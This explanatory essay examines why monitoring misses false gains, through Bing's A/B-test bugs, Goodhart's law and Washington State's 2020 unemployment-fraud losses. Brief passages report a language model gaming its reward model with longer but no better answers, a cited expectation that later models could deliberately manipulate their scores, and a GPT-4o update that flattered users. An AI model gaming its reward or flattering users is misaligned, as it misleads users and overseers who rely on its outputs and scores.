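# Why deployment monitors miss anomalies that show up as good news on headline metrics

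## Headline metrics, monitors and the changes that set off an alarm

When the number of people using an online service falls by a quarter overnight, engineers check whether the login page has failed or yesterday's software release broke something, but they often do nothing when it rises by the same amount. The rise is just as unusual, and its cause can be just as bad, such as a script that opens fake accounts or a fault that counts visitors twice. An organisation that watches mainly for bad numbers can therefore miss an attack or a malfunction that makes its numbers look better.

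A headline metric is a number by which an organisation judges and reports its success, such as weekly users at a chatbot company or claims paid at a benefits agency. A deployment monitor is any system or routine that watches a service in use and has the job of reporting trouble. A program that pages an engineer when logins drop is one, and so is a clerk who reads through a few case files every Friday. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, use a similarly broad definition for AI. Writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, they drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and sorted monitoring into six categories:

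- whether the system still works as intended
- whether the service runs consistently
- whether people get good and transparent results from it
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with the rules
- whether its wider effects on people are good

A false gain can easily fall between these categories. Fraudulent sign-ups are a security problem, but the people who first see the increase probably work on growth or server reliability, and the number looks fine to them.

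### Alarms in one direction and in two

Many automatic monitors compare a metric with its past values. Ross, in *A Deep Dive Into Built-In Anomaly Detection*, describes one such alarm, sold by the monitoring company Splunk. To judge the load on a group of computers at ten on a Monday morning, the software averages the last 15 minutes and compares the result with a baseline. The baseline is the median of the values for the same 15 minutes on the four previous Mondays, so one unusual Monday does not distort it. Suppose the baseline is 1,000 jobs and the operator sets a threshold of 25 percent. The operator can choose an alarm for low values, which fires at 750 jobs or fewer, an alarm for high values, which fires at 1,250 or more, or both.

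A one-sided alarm fires only when a metric moves in the unwanted direction. For example, an alarm for low login counts fires at 750 logins but not at 5,000. A two-sided alarm fires on an unusually large move in either direction, so it would also fire at 5,000.

There are decent reasons to choose a one-sided monitor. Statsig's *One-Sided Test*, a guide for companies that run product experiments, uses crash rate as an example. A team may not care whether a new feature reduces crashes but care a lot whether it increases them. A one-sided statistical test is better at detecting a change in the chosen direction, but it never detects a change in the other. One-sided monitors also save staff time, since somebody has to look into every alarm.

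The software itself does not force this choice on anyone. Alarms in both directions are the default in Datadog's *Anomaly Monitor*, the manual for a commercial monitoring product, and also in Elementary's *anomaly_direction*, which covers a tool for checking data. If there is a lean towards bad news, it lies in what people think the alarms are for. Datadog's two opening illustrations are both falls: unusually low web traffic on a weekday afternoon, and an unexpected drop in logins at a growing site. (Product manuals are weak evidence of how organisations really set their alarms, so this is only suggestive.)

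Ross's reason to watch for rises is that too many jobs may mean the operator needs more capacity. This is sensible advice, but a two-sided alarm is still limited because an engineer can respond to a rise by adding servers without anyone asking who the new users are.

History-based alarms are also weak when a surge lasts. Datadog compares three algorithms on an hour-long anomaly, and two of them soon start to treat the abnormal level as normal. One of those two then flags the return to the original level as an anomaly. The method also needs at least three weeks of data for a metric with a weekly pattern, and Datadog warns of poor results on new metrics. A benefit programme in its first month lacks the history these alarms need.

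### Checks that go behind the number

Three other checks ask whether a gain is real, and none of them depends on a long run of past values.

A counter-metric is a second number, read beside the headline metric, that should worsen if the headline gain is false. A benefits agency that tracks the number of claims paid could also count the people who report that someone else filed a claim in their name. This count lags behind the fraud. Many victims of identity theft in 2020 found out only when their own application failed or a tax form arrived for benefits they had never received, according to *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context* (Weidinger and Simon, 2024), an American Enterprise Institute report.

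A denominator check compares a count with the largest number that could plausibly be genuine. Weidinger and Simon note that in August 2020, about 80 percent of Arizona's 3.4 million workers appeared to have applied for unemployment benefits. An analyst could see that something was wrong without a baseline from earlier years. The check is crude, though, and detects a fraud only once the fraud has grown very large.

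A random audit is a close review of cases drawn at random, including those that raised no flag. The US Department of Labor did something similar with a nationally representative sample of 2,540 cases from Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), the 2020 federal programme for workers not covered by regular unemployment insurance. Its report came out in August 2023, almost two years after the programme ended.

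### Volume, process and outcome

How soon someone could notice a false gain depends on which kind of metric they watch. Volume metrics count how much a service does, process metrics track how fast and smoothly it does it, and outcome metrics measure whether it served its purpose.

| Kind of metric | At an unemployment agency | At a chatbot company | When the number is usually available |
|---|---|---|---|
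| Volume | Claims received, claims paid | Weekly users, messages sent | Within a day |
| Process | Days from claim to first payment | Response time, failed requests | Within days or weeks |
| Outcome | Share of the money that reached eligible people | Share of answers that were true and served the user | Months or years later, or never |

The first two kinds come early because the service produces them as it runs. A computer that pays a claim can automatically log the payment and the date, but somebody has to check whether the claimant was really the person named on the form.

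Rao and colleagues describe the same difficulty for AI. The correct answers needed to check a deployed system often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist. Usage records are also inconclusive. Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study how people use its models, cannot establish for certain what a user intended by a request. Participants in the workshops also named two older problems. One is Goodhart's law, which holds that a number tends to become a poor guide once people are under pressure to move it. The other is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful instead of where the answer is likely to be.

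Outcome metrics, when available, tend to be inferences. *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, separates counts of detected fraud from estimates of its full extent. It concludes that no single figure of either kind completely and reliably captures the fraud.

An organisation can have good volume and process numbers for months while the outcome is bad. In spring 2020, Washington State's unemployment agency sped up its payments while making some of them to impostors. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that did well in tests with users but turned out to flatter them.

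### Unemployment insurance before and after March 2020

US unemployment insurance dates from 1935 and pays a weekly benefit to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. It consists of 53 separate programmes, one for each state, counting the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands as states (Isaacs and Whittaker, 2022, *Unemployment Insurance*, Congressional Research Service). Each state sets its own benefits and taxes within federal requirements. A state workforce agency takes claims, decides who is eligible and pays the benefits, while the Department of Labor oversees the system. Federal rules emphasise prompt payment because the programme is meant to replace lost wages in time for people to pay their rent.

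Two features of the ordinary procedure slowed thieves down. The first was that an agency could ask the former employer to confirm the claimant's wages and reason for leaving, so a thief needed more than a stolen name. Employers had a reason to answer, since the state raises the payroll tax of a firm whose workers claim more often. Weidinger and Simon think this is one possible reason why fraud was a small part of the system's losses before 2020, even though the system had long made many wrong payments of other kinds.

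The second was the waiting week, which claimants typically had to sit out before benefits began and which gave agencies time to run checks. In March 2020 the federal government encouraged states to drop it and generally offered to pay the whole first week of regular benefits in states that did. Officials of the National Association of State Workforce Agencies said that dropping the week left some states less time for fraud checks, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Fraud Surged During the Pandemic* (2024), a report by the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a federal body that oversees pandemic spending.

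The offer was part of the CARES Act, the relief law of 27 March 2020, which also created PUA. PUA covered the self-employed, gig workers, people with too little work history and others whom regular insurance left out. The rules are in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 16-20* (2020). Applicants had to be fully or partly out of work for one of ten reasons connected with COVID-19, such as a diagnosis, a closed school or a closed workplace. The federal government paid the full cost of the benefits and administration.

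For the first nine months, applicants certified their own eligibility. That was enough for the state's minimum weekly benefit, and anyone who wanted more had 21 days to send proof of income. Self-certification made practical sense because a freelance driver has no employer for the agency to call, and states held no wage records for people who had never been part of the insurance system. In the same letter, the department reminded states that they must pay only eligible people, but it had no wage records to give them.

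Two other provisions raised the value of each claim. Every recipient of unemployment benefits, regular or PUA, got an extra $600 a week until late July 2020. PUA claimants could also claim for weeks of unemployment from as early as 27 January 2020, two months before the law passed.

Weidinger and Simon calculate that an application in early May 2020 could easily bring a first payment of more than $5,000. The minimum PUA benefit averaged about $160 a week nationally, and a claim backdated to the first payable week, in early February, covered 13 weeks by 2 May, or $2,080. The $600 weekly supplement, which began at the end of March, added $3,000 over five weeks, for a total of $5,080. Before the pandemic, a thief who got past the employer check would usually have collected a few hundred dollars a week.

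These terms made PUA an obvious target for impostor fraud, in which someone claims a benefit under a stolen identity. On 27 December 2020, Congress limited backdating on new claims and required claimants to document their employment or self-employment, as the U.S. Department of Labor told the states in *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 16-20, Change 4*.

### Three readings of a surge

When a number jumps, people usually have to interpret it before any outcome metric exists. They may see success, because the product is better or the agency is reaching more of the people it should. They may see genuine need, because something has happened that makes more people require the service. Or they may see noise, such as chance variation, duplicate records or a backlog that clears all at once. Managers who see success carry on, those who see need add staff and servers, and those who see noise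 wait for next week's figure. None of these interpretations gives them a reason to check whether the activity is honest.

An adversarial surge, a rise in activity produced by people exploiting a system, can be mistaken for any of these readings, and it is hardest to detect when the reading is largely correct. Between February and April 2020, the US unemployment rate rose from 3.5 to 14.7 percent. That rate comes from a household survey, not from benefit claims, so officials had independent proof that millions of people had lost their jobs. Claims grew far more than unemployment did. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee reports that agencies handled 15 times as many claims in the first three months of the pandemic as they had a year earlier. Because the two figures measure different things, the gap between them is not evidence of fraud. Most of the money went to real claimants, but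 GAO later estimated, in a figure the committee also cites, that fraud accounted for 11 to 15 percent of the benefits paid during the pandemic.

Officials who took the surge for need were therefore mostly right, which made the false part hard to see. This also complicates the idea that organisations miss such anomalies because they are celebrating, since no state agency in April 2020 saw a surge in new claims as a triumph. Any good news was in getting the claims paid. The evidence may well show that anomalies are mistaken for genuine need more often than for success. In those cases a warning against complacency would have done little good, because the agencies already believed they had an emergency but had no quick way to tell how much of it was real.

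## Before 2020: web companies learn to check improvements as well as losses

Large web companies ran into false good news early, because by the 2010s they were running thousands of experiments a year and recording nearly every click. Their main tool was the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the existing version of a product (the control group) or a new version (the treatment group) and compares the two groups' metrics. A holiday that brings more people to the site affects both groups about equally, so a difference between them normally comes from the change in the product. An unemployment agency has no control group to show how many claims it would have received in a month without fraud.

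A control group does not show whether a higher number is good, though. Two experiments at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, raised revenue by a startling amount, but one contained a serious fault while the other tested the most lucrative idea in Bing's history.

### A fault that raised revenue by 30 percent

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a bug made Bing show very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. These increases looked like a major success because two of the Bing executives' main long-term goals, which many projects were meant to advance, were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search.

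Someone who searches Bing for a train timetable and gets useless links will search again in different words, which adds a query. The ads are no better than before, but they look good beside the useless links, so the user clicks on them more often and Bing earns more. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, takes in more money at first, and then gradually loses customers.

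To find a better measure, the team split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is no help in an A/B test, because the test's designers set the size of each group. Queries per session is ambiguous. A rise may mean people are struggling to find things, while a fall may mean they find them faster or give up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if people are satisfied, because satisfied people come back. The team made it a key component of the measure Bing uses to decide whether to adopt a change.

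Suppose a typical user has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries. Bad results raise the number of queries per session to 2.25. If the user still comes back ten times, the total rises 12.5 percent to 22.5. If the frustrated user comes back only eight times, the total drops to 18. A two-week test may well show the gain but miss most of the loss.

Sessions per user is a more reliable guide to whether a change is an improvement than the more sensitive metric Bing used before, but it hardly moves. Running a test for longer does little to make the estimate more precise, so experimenters need more users instead, and even Bing often had too few to detect small changes with much confidence.

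Kohavi and colleagues do not say how the engineers found the bug, so the case is stronger evidence that a bug can raise a headline metric than that the rise misled anyone. A similar gain did mislead people at Amazon. In *Puzzling outcomes in A/B testing*, Greg Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads won their A/B tests there because they raised revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that they were hurting customer happiness and revenue in the long term.

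### An alarm for too much revenue

In 2012, a Bing employee had the lucrative idea of lengthening ad headlines by joining the title to the first line of text below it. Nobody expected much from it, and it sat on a list for more than six months until a developer tried it because the code was easy to write. A few hours into the test, an automatic "revenue-too-high" alert fired, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) handbook on A/B tests.

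Such alerts usually point to a serious bug, such as a system that records each sale twice or a broken page that shows only the ads. This time the gain was real. Revenue rose by 12 percent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. The company repeated the experiment several times over a long period and got the same result.

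In this case, a two-sided alarm fired when nothing was wrong. The false alarm took little more than some staff time, since the team checked the result and kept the feature. The alarm could only flag a result for the team to check. Revenue rose far more in the experiment with the ranking bug than in the one with the longer headlines, so the size of a gain does not show whether it is genuine.

A counter-metric is more informative. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes another Bing experiment, in which engineers blocked unwanted software that was inserting extra ads into the search pages of 3.8 million users. Revenue rose by several million dollars a year, but sessions per user also rose and people found what they wanted faster. A fault like the ranking bug would be unlikely to improve all three.

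By 2017 Microsoft routinely checked its experiments for unexpectedly large metric movements in either direction. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company's system sent alerts after such movements and could automatically stop the experiment.

### Twyman's law

Experimenters at Microsoft were suspicious of spectacular results and invoked Twyman's law: "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". William Anthony Twyman measured radio and television audiences in Britain and apparently never wrote the law down himself, according to *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness*, a later chapter of the same handbook.

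The 2014 paper by Kohavi and colleagues justifies the law with arithmetic. Suppose the effects of past experiments on sessions per user follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25 percent, so most experiments change the metric by less than 0.25 percent. If a new experiment shows a gain of 2 percent, the result lies eight standard deviations from the average, and the chance of a real effect that large is about one in a million billion.

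Even if only one experiment in 10,000 had a bug that produced a false gain of this size, a bug would be about a hundred billion times more likely than a real improvement, so the sensible response is to look for the bug.

That ratio depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, which real effects probably do not follow so far from the average. The same paper estimates that about one Bing experiment in 500 produced a breakthrough, a small change with a very large and repeatable benefit. A strict bell curve would make such results practically impossible. Even if the ratio is much less extreme, checking for bugs first makes sense as long as large gains come from bugs more often than from breakthroughs, which seems to have been the experience at Microsoft.

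Chance also produces false gains, and the paper has a formula for this. Let π be the share of ideas that really work, α the probability that a useless idea passes the statistical test by luck, and 1 − β the probability that a good idea passes. The probability that an idea which passed really works is

(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

With the usual values of 0.05 for α and 0.8 for 1 − β, the answer depends mostly on π. If a third of ideas work, as was typical at Microsoft, an idea that passes has an 89 percent chance of being good. If only one in 500 works, the chance falls to 3.1 percent. Among 500 such ideas, there would be one breakthrough and about 25 failures that pass by chance.

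Kohavi (2022) therefore recommends requiring stronger statistical evidence for surprising results and repeating the experiment. Repetition can expose a result caused by chance, but it is unlikely to expose a bug, because code that counts every search twice will also do so in the repeat.

Five more gains in the Microsoft papers looked real at first. The first three below come from Kohavi and colleagues' 2014 paper, and the other two come from Dmitriev and colleagues.

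| Change | Apparent gain | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| New search suggestions on the MSN home page | Many more searches sent to Bing | The code sent two searches whenever a user picked a suggestion |
| Extra code on Bing's results page, which slowed it down | More clicks per user | The code made the recording of clicks more complete |
| Bing's move to its own delivery network in 2013 | More clicks and fewer abandoned searches over several months | Largely the same, as fewer clicks went unrecorded |
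| MSN mail button that opened a desktop program instead of a website | 28 percent more clicks on the button | Confused users probably clicked again |
| New page of top-selling apps in the Windows Store | 10 percent more views of one type of page | The pages were blank, so users kept reopening them |

The delivery network example is the closest of these to ordinary monitoring. The change to the live service was gradual and came alongside many other improvements, and several teams reported that their metrics were getting better. An engineer comparing each week with the last would have seen steady progress. The team measured the problem in a separate experiment, using a slower method of recording clicks that loses almost none of them. For some browsers, the share of lost clicks fell by more than 60 percent.

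Accurate recording would have prevented the first three mistakes, but not the ones involving the mail button and the blank pages, because people really did click that often. In the mail experiment, clicks on the button next to the mail button also rose by 27 percent. Measures of satisfaction and return visits did not improve, and clicks on the mail button fell quickly from day to day. Microsoft stopped the test halfway through. In Bing's ranking bug, too, all the queries and revenue were real. An organisation that checks only whether its figures are accurate will miss such cases.

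All these examples come from people who built or ran experimentation systems and published the cases as lessons. They show that false gains happened repeatedly at a careful company, but not how many went unnoticed.

### Goodhart's law and four ways for a measure to fail

While Twyman's law concerns a single surprising number, Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure when people try to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes.

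*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the collapse can happen, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In each, an organisation cannot observe its goal directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in that normally rises and falls with the goal.

The regressional variant comes from picking winners. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so whoever picks the highest score also tends to pick a lucky error. Suppose a company tests 20 page designs and keeps the one with the highest score. If real differences between designs are about as large as the random errors, a design that scores 4 percent above average is really only about 2 percent better. It is still a good choice, but the benefit is half what the company thinks. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that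 this should not count as Goodhart's law. The objection seems fair, because score and quality are still linked.

How much harm such errors do depends on how large they can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, in which the measure is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is weak. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, and more common than equally large real differences, then among the top scores a higher score can go with a worse result. Web experiments may be closer to this second case. Successful changes at Bing typically improved a key metric by 0.1 to 1 percent, while a bug could double a count, so the best results would be the most likely to be wrong.

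In the extremal variant, the proxy reaches values at which its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Storm damage estimates based on the gauge will be good on ordinary days but too low in a hurricane. Unemployment claims posed a similar problem in 2020, because the agencies had learned what a rise in claims meant from much smaller rises.

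The causal variant arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training, in which developers often use a program called a reward model to score a language model's answers. Informative answers may tend to be longer, so the reward model learns to favour length. Training the language model to raise its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Bing's ranking bug is another example. People who like a search engine probably use it more, but the bug increased use by making the results worse, without making people like Bing more.

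The adversarial variant needs a second party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a well-known, possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which British officials paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Both the count of dead cobras and the number of live ones rose. Impostor fraud similarly inflates an unemployment agency's count of people helped.

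This variant creates a difficulty that Microsoft's experimenters mostly did not face, because fraudsters, unlike bugs, can adapt to an alarm. A fraudster who knows or guesses that a jump of 25 percent will trigger a review can spread the activity over several weeks to stay below the threshold. Alarms that work well for broken software may therefore work less well for adversarial surges. In 2022 the *Scaling Laws* paper described the language models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate their own scores deliberately, but called it entirely plausible that later systems could.

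### Less scrutiny for welcome results

A false gain does little lasting damage if someone examines it. Kohavi and colleagues wrote in 2014 that teams are inclined to celebrate when an experiment shows that their new feature has succeeded, rather than question the result and look for a cause as they do when it shows failure.

Practitioners have observed this habit, and psychologists have also found it in experiments. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who were hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result, according to a passage by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert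 in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

In a second experiment by Ditto and Lopez, people read unflattering information about a student's intelligence, one card at a time, and could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept turning over more, apparently hoping to find something good.

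Edwards and Smith (1996) called it "widely accepted" that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine information, and set out to explain the process in detail. They studied arguments that conflict with what a person already believes, which tend to get more scrutiny than arguments that agree.

This behaviour can be reasonable, because a surprising claim deserves more checking than an expected one. Someone who feels perfectly well has grounds to doubt a test that reports a dangerous deficiency, so some of the extra waiting in the saliva experiment could be sensible caution. But surprising good news deserves more checking for the same reason. A team that knows most of its ideas fail should be at least as suspicious of a huge gain as of a moderate loss, and if it checks only the loss, surprise cannot be the reason.

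Close attention to bad results is often worthwhile. When MSN increased the number of slides in a picture display from 12 to 16, engagement seemed to fall. Dmitriev and colleagues found that some users had liked the change so much, and clicked so often, that a filter mistook them for automated programs and removed them from the data. Once the team had adjusted the filter, the loss became a large gain. (The episode is also a warning about filters for fake activity, which can throw out the keenest genuine users.)

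A team that investigates only bad results will miss false gains. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that make no difference, and bugs produce a false gain in ten tests and a false loss in another ten. If the team investigates every loss and no gains, it corrects the ten false losses but launches the ten changes that showed false gains and mistakenly records them as successes.

It is less certain how far this applies to organisations, because the saliva experiment involved individuals with a personal stake in a single result. A company can assign the checking to people who gain nothing from a feature's success. Microsoft's experimentation team, which joked that its job was to tell its clients that "their new baby is ugly", partly played this role.

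### Hiding the result until the checks are done

Scientists have another remedy, which is to hide the result from the person who checks the data. In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, Robert MacCoun, a social psychologist at Stanford Law School, and Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Berkeley, called for wider use of this method, which they call blind analysis. Stanford News (2015) describes it as altering the data so that researchers do not know their results until they have mostly finished the analysis.

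Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, which describes the procedure's use in psychology, explains that it needs at least two parties. A data manager disguises the data, and an analyst decides how to clean and analyse them. The data manager reveals the real outcome only after the analyst has settled on a plan. The analyst therefore cannot use a pleasing result as a reason to stop looking for errors.

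Blind analysis would suit an A/B test quite well. A data manager could call the two groups X and Y without revealing which had the new version. If revenue per user differed by 30 percent, the analyst would not know whether the new version had raised or lowered it, and would have the same reason to look for a bug in either case.

Some of Microsoft's checks came close to this in practice. Before looking at whether a change had succeeded, its experimenters checked whether the test had run properly, starting with the number of users in each group. If a test splits a million users evenly at random between two groups, each group should contain 500,000, give or take several hundred. A group of 502,500 would be five standard deviations too large, which almost certainly means that users were assigned or recorded incorrectly. This check works the same way whether the headline metric has risen or fallen.

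Blind analysis has limits outside the laboratory. mathbabe's *Debiasing techniques in science* (2015), a post on a data scientist's blog, welcomes the idea but questions whether it would suit everyday data work, where people look through the data first and then form a story from it. A live test also needs a person or program that can see the real outcome and stop the test if it is hurting users. And because Bing's revenue figures were correct, blinding would have exposed its ranking bug only if the analyst's plan had included checking the search results or a counter-metric.

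The method is harder still to apply to a service with no control group, because nobody can hide a doubling of sign-ups from the staff who handle them. The nearest substitute is to choose the checks in advance, as researchers do when they register a plan before seeing their data. A company could write down what its staff will examine if weekly users change by more than 25 percent, before anyone knows whether the next big change will be up or down.

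## Spring 2020: Washington State pays faster and misses impostor claims

In late March 2020, Washington State's Employment Security Department, which runs unemployment insurance, took an average of nine days to make first payments to claimants, down from 34 two weeks earlier. Over about two weeks in May, it paid more than $570 million to impostors. Both the faster payments and the loss resulted partly from the state's decision to drop the waiting week, which allowed the department to pay claims before its fraud software had finished checking them. But the software would probably have missed most of the false claims anyway, and the department and the state's auditor later disagreed about how much the decision contributed to the loss.

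### From 34 days to nine

Governor Jay Inslee closed schools and restaurants in mid-March and then ordered residents to stay at home. New claims passed 180,000 in the last full week of the month. In 2019, weekly new claims had exceeded 10,000 only four times, according to the Washington State Auditor's *Washington's Unemployment Benefit Programs in 2020* (2021), the main audit of the case.

On 18 March Inslee also allowed the department to drop the waiting week, nine days before the CARES Act offered states money for doing so. People who got their first payment in the week ending 14 March had waited 34 days on average. The average fell to 19 days the following week and to nine in the week of 28 March, when new claims peaked.

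The auditor attributes the improvement largely to the waiver. But dropping one week can directly save a claimant only about seven days, and the average fell by 25. A change in the mix of claims probably explains much of the rest. The auditor grouped claims by the week of their first payment, and a normal week's group includes some disputed claims that have been pending for months. In late March, the group also included many claims filed only days earlier. If 1,000 claimants have waited 34 days and 5,000 new ones have waited four, the average is nine days, even though the first 1,000 were paid no sooner than before.

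Impostors did not cause the fall. Western Washington University's *Agency* reports that state officials later dated the start of the fraud to early March, but it was small at first. Governing's *Unemployment Pay Halts After Fraudulent Claims Rush System* reported the department's mid-May estimate that suspected fraudsters had taken about $40,000 in March and nearly $1.6 million in April. Those figures may be too low, but the department eventually traced almost 90 percent of its known loss to two weeks in May.

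In Washington, a deliberate policy shortened the wait for payment and weakened a safeguard several weeks before the main attack. The case differs from Bing's ranking bug, where the fault itself produced the good number.

### A fraud check that finished too late

Every night the department's software ran a process called Discovery, which checked claims for features associated with past fraud and flagged the risky ones for investigators. Part of the process needed information that took a full day to obtain, so the result came the day after a person filed.

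If an impostor filed on a Monday, discovery would finish on Tuesday. With the waiting week in place, the first payment would normally be more than a week away, so an investigator could look at a flagged claim before any money went out. Without the waiting week, the department could pay some claims on Tuesday before it had the result, and an investigator who opened one of those files on Wednesday would find the claim already paid.

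The department changed the process on 14 May so that it finished before payment. Later accounts of the original timing differ. The Washington State Auditor's *Fraud Investigation Report* (2021) describes it as "an intentional choice", made because of the slow component. The state replied in the Washington State Auditor's *Schedule of Audit Findings and Responses* that Discovery had been "working as intended" as a nightly batch. But Roberts (2020), in *Software flaw hid signs of $576 million state unemployment fraud, officials say*, reported that staff had identified the timing as a flaw in June 2019 and had tried twice to fix it with the software's maker.

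These accounts can all be true. The timing was a reasonable design while the waiting week existed, though some staff saw that it was fragile. Suzi LeVine, the department's commissioner, told Roberts that she and other senior leaders did not hear of the flaw until August 2020, three months after the repair. According to the main audit, management recognised the risk in mid-May, so managers below her may have known sooner. It seems that either nobody who knew about the one-day delay helped decide to pay people sooner, or nobody made the connection.

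A one-day delay was expensive because the first payment could be large. Marc Rockov, an engineer, tried to file a claim after a week's furlough and found that somebody had already opened an account in his name and collected $5,530. The money was seven weekly payments of $790, backdated to February and all paid on 30 April. The $570 million lost in May went to just over 100,000 claims, or roughly $5,500 each, close to what a backdated PUA claim would bring. If the first payment had covered only one week, a fraud check that finished a day late could still have prevented most of the loss on the claims it flagged.

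### Would a check on time have stopped the fraud?

LeVine told Roberts that, by the department's own analysis, Discovery as it stood in March would have stopped only 14.5 percent, or about 12,500, of the roughly 86,000 false claims that the department paid before it detected the fraud. The estimate comes from an agency under investigation and makes the timing look less serious, but it is not especially flattering because it also makes the software look weak.

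The Washington State Auditor also thought the software was too weak. The department had built its defences mainly against people who claim under their own names and lie about their work or income. The impostors used the details of real people, often workers in industries with few layoffs who had probably never claimed before. They also hired people to type in the applications by hand, which made the claims harder to tell from honest ones. The auditor therefore concluded that waiving the waiting week "likely was not a key factor" in how many fraudulent claimants received money. The waiver probably raised the amount paid, since each of them collected at least one extra week of benefits.

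The department gave the waiver more weight than the auditor did. LeVine said it "affected some of the fraud", according to KNKX's *Audit*, and the department's formal reply to the main audit mentioned a different assessment of the waiting week.

The department's view has some merit, because software was not the only check. The department also wrote to each claimant's employer to confirm the job loss, and the employer had about a week to object, as WNYC's *Snail Mail And Debit Cards* explains. With a waiting week, some objections would have arrived before the first payment. But many letters lay unopened in offices closed for the lockdown, and employers who found them had trouble getting through by phone. An extra week would probably have stopped some false claims, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

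The state relaxed two other controls to help people reach their accounts, and neither change seems to have added much fraud. On 27 March it switched off the login codes it normally sent to users' phones. An impostor who opens a new account can have the code sent to his own phone, so the codes would have given little protection. From 7 April to 7 May the department let people open a second account under the same Social Security number. When its internal auditors later checked a selection of claims that they knew or believed to be false, about one in 50 involved an account opened under that exception.

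In the fraud report, the Washington State Auditor suggests that PUA itself may have been the largest single factor, since applicants could qualify by ticking a box. That would also explain the timing. Washington began taking PUA applications on 18 April, a month after it dropped the waiting week, and potentially false claims began to climb steeply within a week.

### The first warnings come from outside

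In late April a federal agency told one of the department's fraud investigators that somebody had filed claims in the names of people who were still working for the City of Seattle. The investigator was answering phones at the time, and the fraud manager gave the tip to somebody else. Managers had moved staff from all over the agency to help the call centre, which had received about 13,000 calls a week before the pandemic and more than 250,000 in the last full week of March.

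More reports came from the same federal contact over the next few days, and from other agencies in early May. The Washington State Auditor found that managers assigned each report to whichever member of the fraud unit was free. The unit had no employees assigned to analyse trends in the data, so nobody was responsible for checking whether the cases were connected. According to the auditor, managers took several weeks to understand the scale of the problem because they were focused on the phones and the surge in claims.

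By then many people outside the department could see part of the fraud. Western Washington University found false claims in the names of 410 of its 2,463 staff. Boeing knew of about 200. Brunner's *How missed 'red flags' helped Nigerian fraud ring 'Scattered Canary' bilk Washington's unemployment system* reports that a fraud officer at an East Coast bank, which had few customers who worked in Washington, noticed at least five deposits from the state's benefit system. The State Auditor's office learned of false claims in the names of its own employees.

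Reports from victims were an obvious counter-metric, but the department could not take them all in. Callers could not get through to its fraud hotline. The fraud unit's email account had a five-gigabyte limit and filled up over one weekend in May, so messages bounced. When the department added an online form, the total number of reports rose from around 7,000 on 15 May to nearly 75,000 on 20 May. The number of reports in early May therefore reflected the capacity of the phone lines and the inbox as much as the amount of fraud.

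On 14 May the U.S. Secret Service's *Massive Fraud Against State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (2020) warned that a well-organised Nigerian fraud ring had so far mainly targeted Washington, and reported signs of attacks in six other states. People outside Washington were receiving several deposits from the state's benefit programme, each in a different person's name. The Secret Service believed that the ring used hundreds or thousands of "mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on, and that losses could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of the stolen identities belonged to first responders, government staff and school employees. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported the alert within two days.

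On the day of the alert, the department's published count for April was only 700 fraudulent claims, totaling $1.6 million, although officials warned that the numbers might rise. The Secret Service described activity in the bank accounts that received the money. The pattern was easy to see there, because one person receiving deposits in five strangers' names looks suspicious even if each of the five claims looks ordinary.

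The department stopped all payments for two days to check whether claims were genuine. Officials later said the emergency measures had prevented at least $200 million in further losses, but the measures also delayed payments to honest claimants. The average wait for a first payment had returned to 30 to 40 days by early June, and for people first paid in early August it was 70 days or more. Judged by its payment times, the department would have seemed to be doing best in late March, when its fraud check ran too late, and worst in August, when the new controls were in place.

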